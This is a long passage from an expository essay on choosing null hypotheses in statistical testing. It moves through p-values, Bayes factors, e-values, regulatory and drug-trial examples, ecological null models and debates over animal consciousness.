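Fisher's second example shows how practical the choice of null hypothesis can be. Charles Darwin had measured 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one plant from a cross between two parents and one from a self-fertilised parent. The crossed plants were 2.6 inches taller on average. For his null hypothesis, Fisher assumed that the differences in height followed a bell curve centred on zero. Experience showed that biological measurements usually fit such a curve well enough, and an exact test was available for it. The average difference was 2.148 standard errors from zero.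 If the null hypothesis were true, it would be more than 2.145 standard errors from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time. Fisher called the result significant, "though barely so".

Counting pairs, as in the cold trial, gives a clearer result. The crossed plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs. If each plant were equally likely to be taller, a split at least this uneven would happen only 0.7% of the time. Under both null hypotheses, crossing makes no difference, but the p-values differ because the tests use different features of the data. A botanist who is sure that crossing helps could run either test.

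The limit on false findings applies to each test separately. Someone who tests twenty true null hypotheses at the 5% level, using independent data, has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. Wheatley and Sornette (2019), in *Statistical witch-hunts*, describe a portfolio manager who searched United Nations data for something that predicted American share prices. He found that the best predictor was butter production in Bangladesh, and published the result as a joke.

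### Where the courtroom comparison fails

Like Banerjee and colleagues, Wheatley and Sornette compare a statistical test with a criminal trial. They match the parts of the two in much the same way, but most of the matches are only partly accurate.

| Statistical test | Criminal trial | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Null hypothesis** | Presumption of innocence | The presumption protects the accused. The null hypothesis makes a calculation possible. |
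| **Significance level** | Standard of proof | The level limits errors over many tests. The standard applies to the evidence in one case. |
| **Test statistic** | Summary of the evidence | Jurors weigh many kinds of evidence. A test reduces the data to one number. |
| **Rejecting the null** | Conviction | Scientists usually want to see the result repeated. |
| **Not rejecting the null** | Acquittal | An acquittal usually ends the case. Researchers can collect more data. |

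The type I error rate does not measure how much doubt remains in a particular case. In the 37-pair trial, the researchers reject the null hypothesis whether the treated patient recovers first in 24 pairs or in all 37, and the error rate of their rule is 4.9% either way. But a result of 24 pairs favours the stated effect over no effect by only 4.2 to 1, while a result of 37 favours it by about 255,000 to 1. A juror deciding whether reasonable doubt remained would want to know which result the trial produced.

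Wheatley and Sornette run into this difficulty themselves. They cite an estimate that about 4% of people on death row in the United States are innocent, and call it a "cosmic coincidence" that this is so close to the usual significance level of 5%. But the 4% is the share of convicted people who are innocent, whereas the significance level corresponds to the share of innocent defendants whom the courts convict. Suppose courts try 900 guilty people and 100 innocent ones, and convict 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. They convict 725 people, of whom 5, or 0.7%, are innocent.

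A p-value has the same limitation. It is like the probability that an innocent person would look at least as guilty as this defendant. In the earlier example of blood from a crime scene, 5% of people who had not left the blood would match it, but the probability that a matching defendant had left it could still be only 17%.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also less final than an acquittal. The prosecution normally has only one chance to prove its case, so a defendant acquitted on weak evidence stays free even if better evidence turns up later. But if a ten-pair trial fails to show that the cold remedy works, the researchers can run the trial again with 37 pairs.

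### How many rejections are mistakes

The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on what researchers choose to test. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows this with an example. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each test has a power of 0.8 and a type I error rate of 0.05.

| | Drug works | Drug does not work | Total |
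|---|---|---|---|
| **Test rejects the null** | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| **Test does not reject the null** | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Of the 125 rejections, 45 are false, or 36%. The tests worked as intended, because they rejected only 5% of the 900 true null hypotheses. But a reader who sees only the significant results and believes them all will be wrong more than a third of the time.

If half of the drugs worked, 6% of the rejections would be false. If a tenth of them worked and the tests had a power of 0.2, 69% would be false. For homeopathic pills that are identical to the placebo, every rejection would be false. Usually nobody knows what share of the hypotheses in a field are true, so 36% is an illustration, not an estimate for medicine as a whole.

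These figures combine strong results with ones that only just pass. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is weaker evidence than the average rejection. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger found that, for a wide range of alternative hypotheses, a p-value of p cannot favour the alternative by more than

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For a p-value of 0.05, this is about 2.5 to 1. Someone who started at 50% should still think that the null hypothesis has at least a 29% chance of being true. Colquhoun recommends requiring a p-value of 0.001 or less to keep the share of false discoveries below 5%.

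Significant results also tend to exaggerate the effect, because a study is more likely to pass the threshold if chance has made the effect look larger than it is. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments in which the true difference between two groups was 1. About 78% gave significant results, and the average observed difference in those was 1.14.

### A rejected null hypothesis that predicts better

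A test can reject the null hypothesis even when the null hypothesis predicted the data better than the alternative did. Suppose researchers take n measurements of a quantity that varies with a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero. The alternative is that the true mean could be any value, with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on zero, also with a standard deviation of 1.

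Under the null hypothesis, the observed mean has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1/n. Under the alternative, the true mean varies as well, so the variance is 1 + 1/n. Let z be the number of standard errors between the observed mean and zero. Dividing the height of the first bell curve at the observed mean by the height of the second gives the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis:

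√(1 + n) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)]

If z is 1.96, the p-value is 0.05 and the result is just significant, however many measurements there are. But the Bayes factor changes.

| Measurements | Observed mean | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 to 1 against the null |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.1 to 1 for the null |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 for the null |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 146 to 1 for the null |

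With 10,000 measurements, the observed mean is 0.02, a little further from zero than expected under the null hypothesis. But under the alternative, the mean could fall almost anywhere between −2 and 2, so a value this close to zero is very unlikely. The null hypothesis predicts the result badly, but still much better than the alternative does.

Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Jeffreys described the effect in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 how extreme it could become. In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) says that statisticians still disagree about how to resolve it.

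Defenders of ordinary tests reply that the Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative allows, as it did in the dispute over Bem's experiments. The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed this out in the same year as Lindley's paper. If the alternative allows only small effects, so that the standard deviation of the possible effects is 0.02 instead of 1, the 10,000 measurements favour the alternative by about 2 to 1.

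This reply is correct, but it does not make a p-value of 0.05 strong evidence. Even if the true mean equals the observed mean, which is the most favourable alternative, the data are only 6.8 times as likely as under the null hypothesis. A better defence is that researchers don't have to keep the threshold at 0.05. With 10,000 measurements, they could require the observed mean to be five standard errors from zero and still be almost certain to detect a true mean of 0.1. Neyman and Pearson's approach allows this because it lets the investigator decide how to balance the two errors.

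### Five sigma and the Higgs boson

Particle physicists require an excess of five standard deviations, or five sigma, before they announce a discovery. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of an excess at least that large is about 1 in 3.5 million.

Physicists are so strict partly because they look in many places. If they search 100 separate ranges of energy, they have about a 13% chance of finding a three-sigma excess somewhere by luck, but only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of finding a five-sigma one. They have also seen weaker signals disappear with more data, and they know they may have misjudged their instruments' errors. The threshold doesn't fully protect against such mistakes. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported a six-sigma result in which particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists doubted it, and the team later traced the error mainly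 to a badly connected cable.

With a fixed threshold, a result can also count as significant when the data favour the null hypothesis, which is known as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) gives an example in which an experiment records 10 events, exactly as many as the new-particle hypothesis predicts, and the excess is 5.2 sigma. A much larger set of data then contains 31 events, an excess of 5.3 sigma. But the new-particle hypothesis now predicts far more than 31, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours the null hypothesis. The threshold ought to become stricter as the data increase, but there is no obvious way to decide by how much.

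On 4 July 2012, two teams at the CERN laboratory near Geneva announced a new particle. They suspected it was the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in the 1960s. According to Cousins, the ATLAS team had a result of five sigma. The CMS team had five sigma from a similar analysis, and 4.9 when it included other ways the particle can decay.

The 1 in 3.5 million is the chance of such an excess if there is no new particle, not the chance that the Higgs boson does not exist. Most physicists already expected to find the particle, because the Standard Model, their main theory of particles and forces, needed it. Weissman points out that "no new particle" looks like a natural null hypothesis, but that here it would have overturned the whole structure of particle physics. He exaggerates slightly, since some theorists had worked out alternatives without a Higgs boson. Still, the null hypothesis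 contradicted the established theory, so under Whately's presumption in favour of the existing position, physicists would have presumed that the particle existed.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson had good reasons to use the null hypothesis that it did not exist, even if they were almost sure that it did. They could calculate from the known particles how many events to expect without a Higgs boson, and they did not want to announce a discovery that was only a random fluctuation.

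### Measuring evidence by betting

Rozeboom thought an experiment should change how strongly scientists believe a hypothesis, not force them to accept or reject it. He imagined a gambler who is always either certain that a horse will win or certain that it will lose. The gambler accepts terrible odds on some horses, refuses excellent odds on others, and soon loses his money.

Statisticians including Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Peter Grünwald have used betting to build a different kind of test. Someone who doubts the null hypothesis makes bets that would be fair if it were true. The e-value is the amount of money she ends up with for every pound she started with. (The "epistemic value" that Stern, Pereira and colleagues (2022) describe in *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* is also called an e-value, but it is a Bayesian measure of support for a hypothesis and involves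 no betting.)

In the cold trial, the null hypothesis makes each pair equivalent to the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the gambler thinks that the treated patient will recover first 70% of the time. Before each pair, she bets 40% of her money at even odds on the treated patient. If she wins, her money grows by a factor of 1.4, and if she loses, it shrinks by a factor of 0.6. The average of the two is 1, so the bet is fair if the remedy does nothing. After eight wins and two losses, she has

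1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3

pounds for every pound she started with. This is the same as the likelihood ratio for the trial, because she chose her bets to match the alternative hypothesis. A Bayes factor can also be an e-value. In the example with 10,000 measurements, a gambler who spread her bets according to the alternative hypothesis would have about 7 pence left from each pound, although the p-value was 0.05.

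E-values limit false findings even when researchers haven't fixed the size of the trial in advance. Suppose the gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt, and plans to stop as soon as she has £20. If the null hypothesis is true, her bets are fair, so she cannot end up with more than £1 on average, and her chance of reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. Researchers who reject the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 therefore have a type I error rate of at most 5%, even if they check the results after every patient and stop whenever they like. With ordinary p-values, someone who checks at five evenly spaced points in a trial, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will reject a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time.

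The protection makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis with e-values. Nine pairs out of ten are enough to reject it in the ordinary test, but they would leave this gambler with only £12.40. But she can carry her winnings into another trial. After the eight pairs out of ten, she needs to multiply her money by about 3.8 in the next trial to reach £20. The 5% limit still holds even if the researchers ran the second trial only because the first looked promising.

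A low e-value may just mean that the gambler bet badly. If she had bet as though the treated patient would recover first 99% of the time, the same eight wins and two losses would have left her with 9 pence.

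## How the choice of null hypothesis changes the verdict

Suppose a factory wants to use a new chemical. Toxicologists estimate its harm at 2 units, with a standard error of 1.5, and everyone agrees that harm of 4 units or more would be unacceptable.

If the null hypothesis is that the chemical does no harm, the estimate of 2 units is 1.33 standard errors above zero, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. The test does not reject the null hypothesis, so the factory can say that nobody has shown any harm. But if the null hypothesis is that the harm is at least 4 units, the estimate is 1.33 standard errors below 4, and the p-value is again about 0.09. The factory's neighbours can say that nobody has shown the chemical is acceptable. The test fails to reject whichever hypothesis people choose as the null, even though an estimate of 2 is equally probable whether the true harm is 0 or 4.

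| Estimate and standard error | p-value if the null is "no harm" | p-value if the null is "harm of at least 4" | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 ± 1.5** | 0.09 | 0.09 | Neither rejection |
| **1 ± 1.5** | 0.25 | 0.02 | Harm below 4, perhaps none |
| **3 ± 1.5** | 0.02 | 0.25 | Some harm, perhaps 4 or more |
| **2 ± 0.5** | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | Some harm, but less than 4 |

With a standard error of 0.5, the tests reject both hypotheses, so the choice of null no longer matters. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about nine times as much data, although one and a half times as much would be just enough to reject both hypotheses if the estimate stayed at 2. Someone who still wanted to ban a chemical that does 2 units of harm would be disagreeing about the limit.

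Weissman asks whether a new chlorinated hydrocarbon should count as safe or unsafe until someone proves otherwise, and complains that the answer can depend on "who manages to call dibs on null status".

### Rules for choosing the null

Discussing a similar case in 1977, Jerzy Neyman advised making the null whichever hypothesis it would be worse to reject wrongly, because researchers set the type I error rate directly. For a manufacturer, the worse mistake may be to call a harmless chemical carcinogenic, so its null hypothesis is that the chemical does not cause cancer. The people who will be exposed to the chemical would choose the opposite null. To apply Neyman's rule, a regulator acting for both groups has to decide whose loss matters more. The regulator could also keep "no harm" as the null and relax the significance level. At 0.10 instead of 0.05, the first estimate in the table would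 count as evidence of harm.

Another rule is to choose the simpler hypothesis. *Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) discusses a version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compared the strict limit on type I errors to Occam's razor because it makes researchers slow to add effects to their account of the world. Bausman and Halina think this misunderstands what the null hypothesis is for. In a memory experiment, for example, people differ in age and education, so researchers assign them to groups at random to spread out these differences. The null hypothesis represents the effects of this known variation. Researchers can estimate the size of the variation from the differences within each group, and they reject the null hypothesis only when the variation is unlikely to explain the result. They don't favour the null hypothesis for its simplicity.

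The null hypothesis can also come from current theory. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, say that it originally stood for whatever researchers expected to be the norm. If the factory's chemical closely resembled several known poisons, this rule would favour "harmful" as the null. When nobody knows the norm, one textbook they quote suggests choosing a "dull or disappointing" outcome. But that choice depends on who is judging, since a finding of no harm might be dull to a toxicologist and welcome to the factory.

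### Accepting a hypothesis and the cost of being wrong

Neyman's rule makes the test depend on how serious each error would be, and the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid considering this. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

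Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions. If a batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, a scientist cannot choose one standard of evidence that suits both uses.

Jeffrey's proposal works well for the factory, and the calculation does not need a null hypothesis. Someone who began by thinking that every amount of harm was equally likely would now put the probability of unacceptable harm at about 9%. By the same threshold that can guide a court, a ban makes sense if wrongly allowing the chemical would be more than about ten times as bad as wrongly banning it.

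Rudner had anticipated the reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 9%. This is not very convincing, since a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting a further claim about it. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger argument in 2000. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, and pathologists have to decide how to count them before anyone can calculate a probability. Researchers could report the results both ways, but a long study involves too many such choices to do this for all of them.

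Rudner and Jeffrey can therefore both be partly right. When scientists report probabilities, they leave the largest value judgement, whether to ban the chemical, to the people responsible for that decision, but they still make some smaller ones themselves.

### When better measurement helps a weak theory

The psychologist Paul Meehl noticed in 1967 that more precise experiments made it easier for a theory to gain support in psychology but harder in physics. Psychologists usually tested the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference and treated its rejection as support for their theory. Physicists more often tested the value their own theory predicted, so rejection counted against the theory.

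Meehl thought that a difference of exactly zero was almost never true in psychology. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, he reported, 91% of the associations between 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and an interest in woodworking, were statistically significant. With enough data, researchers could reject nearly any null hypothesis of zero difference. A theory with no merit would then have about an even chance of success if it predicted only the direction of a difference.

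Suppose two groups differ by 0.05 standard deviations. One theory is worthless and is as likely to predict the wrong direction as the right one. Another theory is also false but predicts a difference of exactly 0.20 standard deviations.

| | 50 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a one-sided test rejects "no difference" and so supports the vague theory** | 5.5% | 49% |
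| **Chance that a two-sided test rejects the exact theory's prediction** | 12% | Almost 100% |

More data make the vague theory much more likely to succeed by luck and the exact theory much more likely to be refuted. The direction of a difference is still some evidence. If a good theory would predict the direction correctly every time and a worthless one half the time, a correct prediction favours the good theory by 2 to 1. It is a mistake to treat a tiny p-value as stronger support for the theory than that.

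In 1994 another psychologist, Jacob Cohen, called the hypothesis of exactly zero effect the "nil hypothesis". If it is always false, rejecting it is never a mistake. The usual 5% limit on wrong rejections then protects against an error that cannot happen, while researchers with small samples still miss real effects. Cohen recommended reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in a stated share of studies. He suspected that researchers left these intervals out because they were "so embarrassingly large".

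The strength of this criticism depends on the subject. An effect of exactly zero is quite plausible for precognition or for a homeopathic pill identical to the placebo, but much less plausible when the question is whether firstborn children like school more than their siblings do.

### How regulators reverse the null

If a company only had to show that its test found no significant harm, it could pass by running a small, careless study. Regulators can prevent this by making harm the null hypothesis.

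The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on groundwater near waste sites uses two opposite null hypotheses. At a site with no known contamination, the null hypothesis is that the water is within the limit. Once the agency has established that the water is contaminated and the operator has begun to clean it up, the null becomes that the water is still above the limit, and the operator has to produce enough evidence to reject it.

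The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar change for diabetes drugs in 2008, after an analysis had linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. Before approval, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. If it had not ruled out a 30% increase, it generally had to continue testing after approval. If a drug had no effect on the risk, the company needed about 122 such events to have a 90% chance of ruling out an 80% increase, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out a 30% increase. The FDA withdrew this guidance in 2020, after the large trials that followed had not found the danger it feared.

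Makers of generic drugs must reject two null hypotheses. One is that patients absorb less than 80% as much of the generic as of the original, and the other is that they absorb more than 125% as much. Statisticians call this two one-sided tests. Each test has a 5% type I error rate, and because the true figure cannot be both too low and too high, the chance of wrongly declaring the drugs equivalent is also at most 5%. The maker passes both tests if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 80% and 125%. Regulators kept these limits for ordinary tablets and capsules in M13A, an international guideline adopted in 2024.

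Suppose three trials of different sizes all find that patients absorb 105% as much of a generic drug.

| Trial | 90% confidence interval | Test of "no difference" | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 86% to 128% | Not rejected | Equivalence not shown |
| **Medium** | 95% to 116% | Not rejected | Equivalence shown |
| **Large** | 102% to 109% | Rejected | Equivalence shown |

If regulators required only a nonsignificant difference, the small trial would pass despite being too imprecise to show anything useful. The large trial would fail because it detected a real difference, even though that difference is too small to matter.

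Dale (2023), in *Confirming the Null*, extends this reasoning to hypotheses in general. If a confidence interval contains only values that a hypothesis allows, the data confirm the hypothesis. If it contains none of them, the data reject the hypothesis. If it contains some values of each kind, the result is inconclusive, and neither the hypothesis nor its alternative is accepted by default. For the hypothesis that the factory's harm is below 4 units, the result is inconclusive with the larger standard error, because the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. With the smaller standard error, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8, so the data confirm the hypothesis.

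On this account, data can confirm that an effect lies within a range around zero but not that it is exactly zero, because an interval always has some width and so includes other values. Like Rozeboom, Dale argues that failing to reject a false null is a mistake only if one then accepts it.

Dale accepts that Bayesians can confirm an exact value if they give it a positive prior probability, as with the fair coin. But Dale notes that frequentists, who define probability by what happens in repeated trials, do not assign probabilities to hypotheses. The difference matters less in practice, because a factory or a drug company usually needs to know only that an effect is small enough to ignore, though someone still has to decide how small that is.

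### A trial that passed by one margin and failed by another

Companies often test a new drug against an established one, because it would be wrong to give patients a placebo when a good treatment exists. The new drug may be more convenient or have fewer side effects, so the company only has to show that it is not much worse. In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least a stated margin.

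The SPORTIF V trial compared ximelagatran with warfarin, an older anti-clotting drug that requires regular blood tests. It included 3,922 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Each year, 1.6% of the patients on ximelagatran and 1.2% of those on warfarin had a stroke or a blocked artery elsewhere in the body. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.13 percentage points in favour of ximelagatran to 1.03 points against it. The investigators had set the margin for non-inferiority at 2 points. Because the whole interval fell within that margin, they reported in 2005 that ximelagatran was not inferior to warfarin.

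The trial's investigators chose a margin of two percentage points when they expected about 3.1% of patients on warfarin to have strokes each year. The actual rate was 1.2%, so the margin would have allowed a rate of 3.2% on ximelagatran, more than two and a half times as high.

In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials, the FDA analyzes the same results using ratios. Six older trials compared warfarin with a placebo, and a cautious reading of them is that patients without warfarin have at least 1.9 times the risk of a stroke. A new drug that multiplied the risk by 1.9 compared with warfarin might therefore be no better than a placebo. To preserve at least half of warfarin's benefit, the FDA sets the margin at 1.38, the square root of 1.9. In SPORTIF V, ximelagatran multiplied the risk by an estimated 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The trial failed by this standard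 because the upper limit is above 1.38, and since it is also above 1.9, the trial could not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo.

An ordinary test of "no difference" would not have rejected its null hypothesis either. The FDA declined to approve the drug in 2004, partly because it could damage the liver. In 2009 a larger trial, RE-LY, tested dabigatran against warfarin with a margin of 1.46. The higher of its two doses multiplied the risk by 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.82). This showed that the dose was better than warfarin, so the choice of margin hardly mattered.

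Even with the null reversed, a carelessly run trial can favor a worse drug. If many patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the two drugs will look more alike. The FDA therefore also wants evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. Margins can also accumulate over successive trials, because a drug slightly worse than warfarin could become the standard for the next trial, and the drug that passes that trial might be slightly worse again.

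### The precautionary principle

Some environmental agreements apply the precautionary principle when evidence is missing. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This only blocks the argument that governments should do nothing because nobody has proved the harm; it does not make harm the null hypothesis. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further and says that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

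The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. A factory that cannot use a new chemical may use an older, more dangerous one. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects some patients but lets others die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks.

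Defenders of the precautionary principle have answered Sunstein's objection by restricting the principle. Stephen Gardiner would guard against the worst outcome only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people would lose little they care about by being careful. Daniel Steel requires any version of the principle to be consistent, so that it cannot recommend a precaution it would also prohibit. These restrictions avoid the objection, but they make the principle much less like a burden of proof, because a regulator has to compare the possible harms of banning the chemical with those of allowing it.

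In the factory's case, "at least 4 units" is a sensible null hypothesis if wrongly allowing the chemical would be the worse mistake. But an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.5 would not justify concluding that the harm is at least 4.

### Birds that never share an island

Ecologists have argued for half a century about whether competition determines which bird species live on which islands. In 1975 Jared Diamond described pairs of similar species near New Guinea that never lived on the same island, including two species of cuckoo-dove. He called these patterns checkerboards and attributed many of them to competition, with one species keeping the other out.

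Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that some checkerboards would appear even if species did not affect each other. For example, if two species each live on 6 of 20 islands and settle independently, they will form a checkerboard, sharing no island, about 8% of the time. Connor and Simberloff used a computer to rearrange species among islands at random, keeping the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species lived on the same. They compared the results with where birds and bats actually lived in Vanuatu and the West Indies, and concluded that much of what Diamond had attributed to competition could be due to chance.

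Diamond and his colleague Michael Gilpin objected that competition might already have influenced the numbers that the computer kept fixed. In an extreme case, there are two species and two islands, and each species has driven the other off one island. The fixed totals are then one species per island and one island per species. The only other arrangement with those totals swaps the two species, and that is also a checkerboard. The null hypothesis therefore always predicts a perfect checkerboard, so no test based on it could detect the competition. Diamond and Gilpin also complained that Connor and Simberloff had mixed likely competitors with many pairs of species that had no reason to compete, which could hide a real effect.

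These objections show that the test could have missed competition, but they don't show that competition caused the checkerboards, because two species may also live on different islands if they prefer different habitats. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, questioned whether anyone could infer competition from geographical distributions alone. Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011), in *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*, had earlier said that a paper by Collins and others left out more than 80% of the available data, and that correcting its faults would have strengthened the evidence for competition. In a later reply, Connor and colleagues were still answering complaints that they had analysed each group of islands separately and not plotted the birds' ranges on maps.

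Automatic procedures have not settled which null hypothesis to use. Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, examine an attempt to rank 84 tests, each of which combines one of 14 ways of generating random communities with one of 6 ways of measuring a pattern. Its designers scored the tests on artificial communities generated in a fifteenth way. Molina and Stone object that this favours whichever null hypothesis most resembles the fifteenth. An ecologist should instead ask, for example, whether some islands support more species for reasons unrelated to competition. If so, it makes sense for the null hypothesis to keep the number of species on each island fixed.

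Connor and Simberloff's null hypothesis at least made testable predictions. The more serious mistake is to accept it as the explanation when a test fails to reject it. Bausman and Halina call a hypothesis a "pseudo-null" if it is likewise accepted by default but does not serve as the null in a statistical test. Their ecological example is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, in which every individual has the same chances of reproducing, dying and migrating, whatever its species. Hubbell wrote that when this theory fits the data, it "shifts the burden of proof" to anyone who wants a more complex one.

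A good fit to species abundances may not distinguish the neutral theory from its rivals. Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala imagined two communities so different that no member of either could survive in the other. Differences between species matter there, yet the neutral theory can still describe how common each species is. If the neutral theory and an explanation based on species differences predict the same abundances, the likelihood ratio is 1, and calling one of them the null adds no evidence for it.

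Statistical penalties for complexity would not automatically favour Hubbell's neutral theory, though he might argue that it is simpler because it leaves out competition between species. These penalties count adjustable quantities. Bausman and Halina point out that the neutral theory has three, while one older theory that includes such competition has only two.

### Do animals lack minds by default?

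Bausman and Halina's other example is the dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. A chimpanzee that wants to steal food from a competitor prefers food that the competitor cannot see. Most researchers think this is because it keeps track of what the competitor sees. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues suggest it may instead be following a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that has nothing between it and the competitor's eyes. They call this explanation the null hypothesis and say researchers must refute it before they have any evidence that chimpanzees understand minds.

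In an experiment, the statistical null hypothesis is that the chimpanzee's choices reflect only things such as the order of the trials and the position of the food. Rejecting it leaves both explanations possible. The proposed rule about behaviour is a further claim about how chimpanzees think, and its supporters usually describe it after they know the results. Bausman and Halina argue that it needs evidence as much as its rival does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* draws the same distinction and says that anyone who prefers one explanation has to give a reason, such as independent evidence or better predictions.

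Andrews and Huss find a different fault in the sceptical default. Psychology students learn that type I errors are worse than type II errors, and many infer that it is worse to credit an animal with a human ability it lacks than to deny it one it has. But a type II error can mean failing to reject a false null hypothesis, in which case the researcher has made no false claim but has not shown that the animal lacks the ability. It can also mean accepting a false null hypothesis, which is a false claim, just as a type I error is. Sceptics who say that animals lack an ability are making a claim that could be false, so they cannot defend it as merely withholding judgment. Andrews and Huss quote a paper in which Povinelli and others write that a certain kind of reasoning "evolved in only one lineage – ours".

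Several proposals would replace the sceptical default. Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that researchers underestimate animals partly because they guard against false positives and partly because they choose the simplest hypothesis as the null. The published version proposes keeping the usual tests but using the best-supported hypothesis as the null. This would bring in useful information from evolution and earlier experiments. But the test would then favour a hypothesis that may already have a higher prior probability, so a Bayesian would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, rejects default models altogether.

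Some null hypotheses are so flexible that no success by an animal could count against them. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina argues that a powerful enough form of associative learning can explain success on all the standard tests of causal reasoning, so more of those tests would not show which of the two an animal is using. She recommends studying animals' mistakes and limits, where the two explanations are more likely to predict different results.

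In *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposes reversing the default for consciousness. Researchers usually look for observable signs of consciousness, but she argues that they will find some in almost any animal, even a sponge, and that these signs can't show which animals are conscious without a good theory of consciousness. She thinks researchers will develop such a theory sooner if they start from the premise that all animals are conscious.

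Andrews's proposal gives scientists a reason to assume in their research that all animals are conscious, but not a reason to believe it. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, agrees with much of the proposal but separates an "actual hypothesis", which should reflect the evidence, from a "working hypothesis", which should lead to useful research. A scientist might assume that sponges are conscious when designing an experiment and still think it improbable. Sebo warns that people may confuse the two, and that repeating a working hypothesis can make it seem more credible.

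Sebo describes two approaches to deciding how to treat animals. One is to make whichever assumption avoids the worse mistake, as Neyman's rule does. The other is to multiply probabilities by what is at stake. Under this approach, if ants have a 10% chance of being conscious, and could suffer 10% as much as humans if they are, the worst ant pain would get about 1% of the weight of the worst human pain. This avoids choosing a default, but it relies on numbers that nobody knows with much confidence. Sebo also notes that the worse mistake may differ from case to case. Treating conscious animals as objects could cause suffering on a vast scale, whereas wrongly believing that AI systems are conscious could lead people to give them political power.

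### The case for a sceptical default

The best arguments of sceptics about animal consciousness do not depend on calling anything a null hypothesis. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, presents them through an imaginary sceptic. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can respond to objects they say they cannot see. One patient walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles, although he reported no conscious vision. Similar behaviour in an animal may therefore be weak evidence of conscious experience. People also see minds where there are none, even in a triangle moving around a screen, so their first impressions of animals need correcting.

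The sceptic adds that science should admit only causes that researchers have independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing the effect. Someone who sees footprints in the snow can reasonably infer that a person walked past, but if scientists could invent a cause whenever they needed one, they would soon have far too many. Charles Darwin tried to meet the sceptic's standard by describing how breeders change domestic animals before he used selection to explain the origin of species.

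Similar reasoning supports Connor and Simberloff. An ecologist who looks at enough pairs of birds will find some that seem to avoid each other, and competition is an easy explanation. A strict standard also makes sense when few of the hypotheses researchers test are true, as in Colquhoun's example of the 1,000 drugs.

These are good reasons to require strong evidence before claiming that an animal is conscious or that competition shaped a community, but they do not support claiming the opposite. Birch's sceptic mostly respects this limit by treating complex behaviour as inconclusive. But a strict standard can do harm even when nobody makes a claim. Birch argues, through another character in the dialogue, that scientists usually worry more about affirming a falsehood than about missing an important truth, and that this is the wrong balance when the missed truth could be that animals are suffering.

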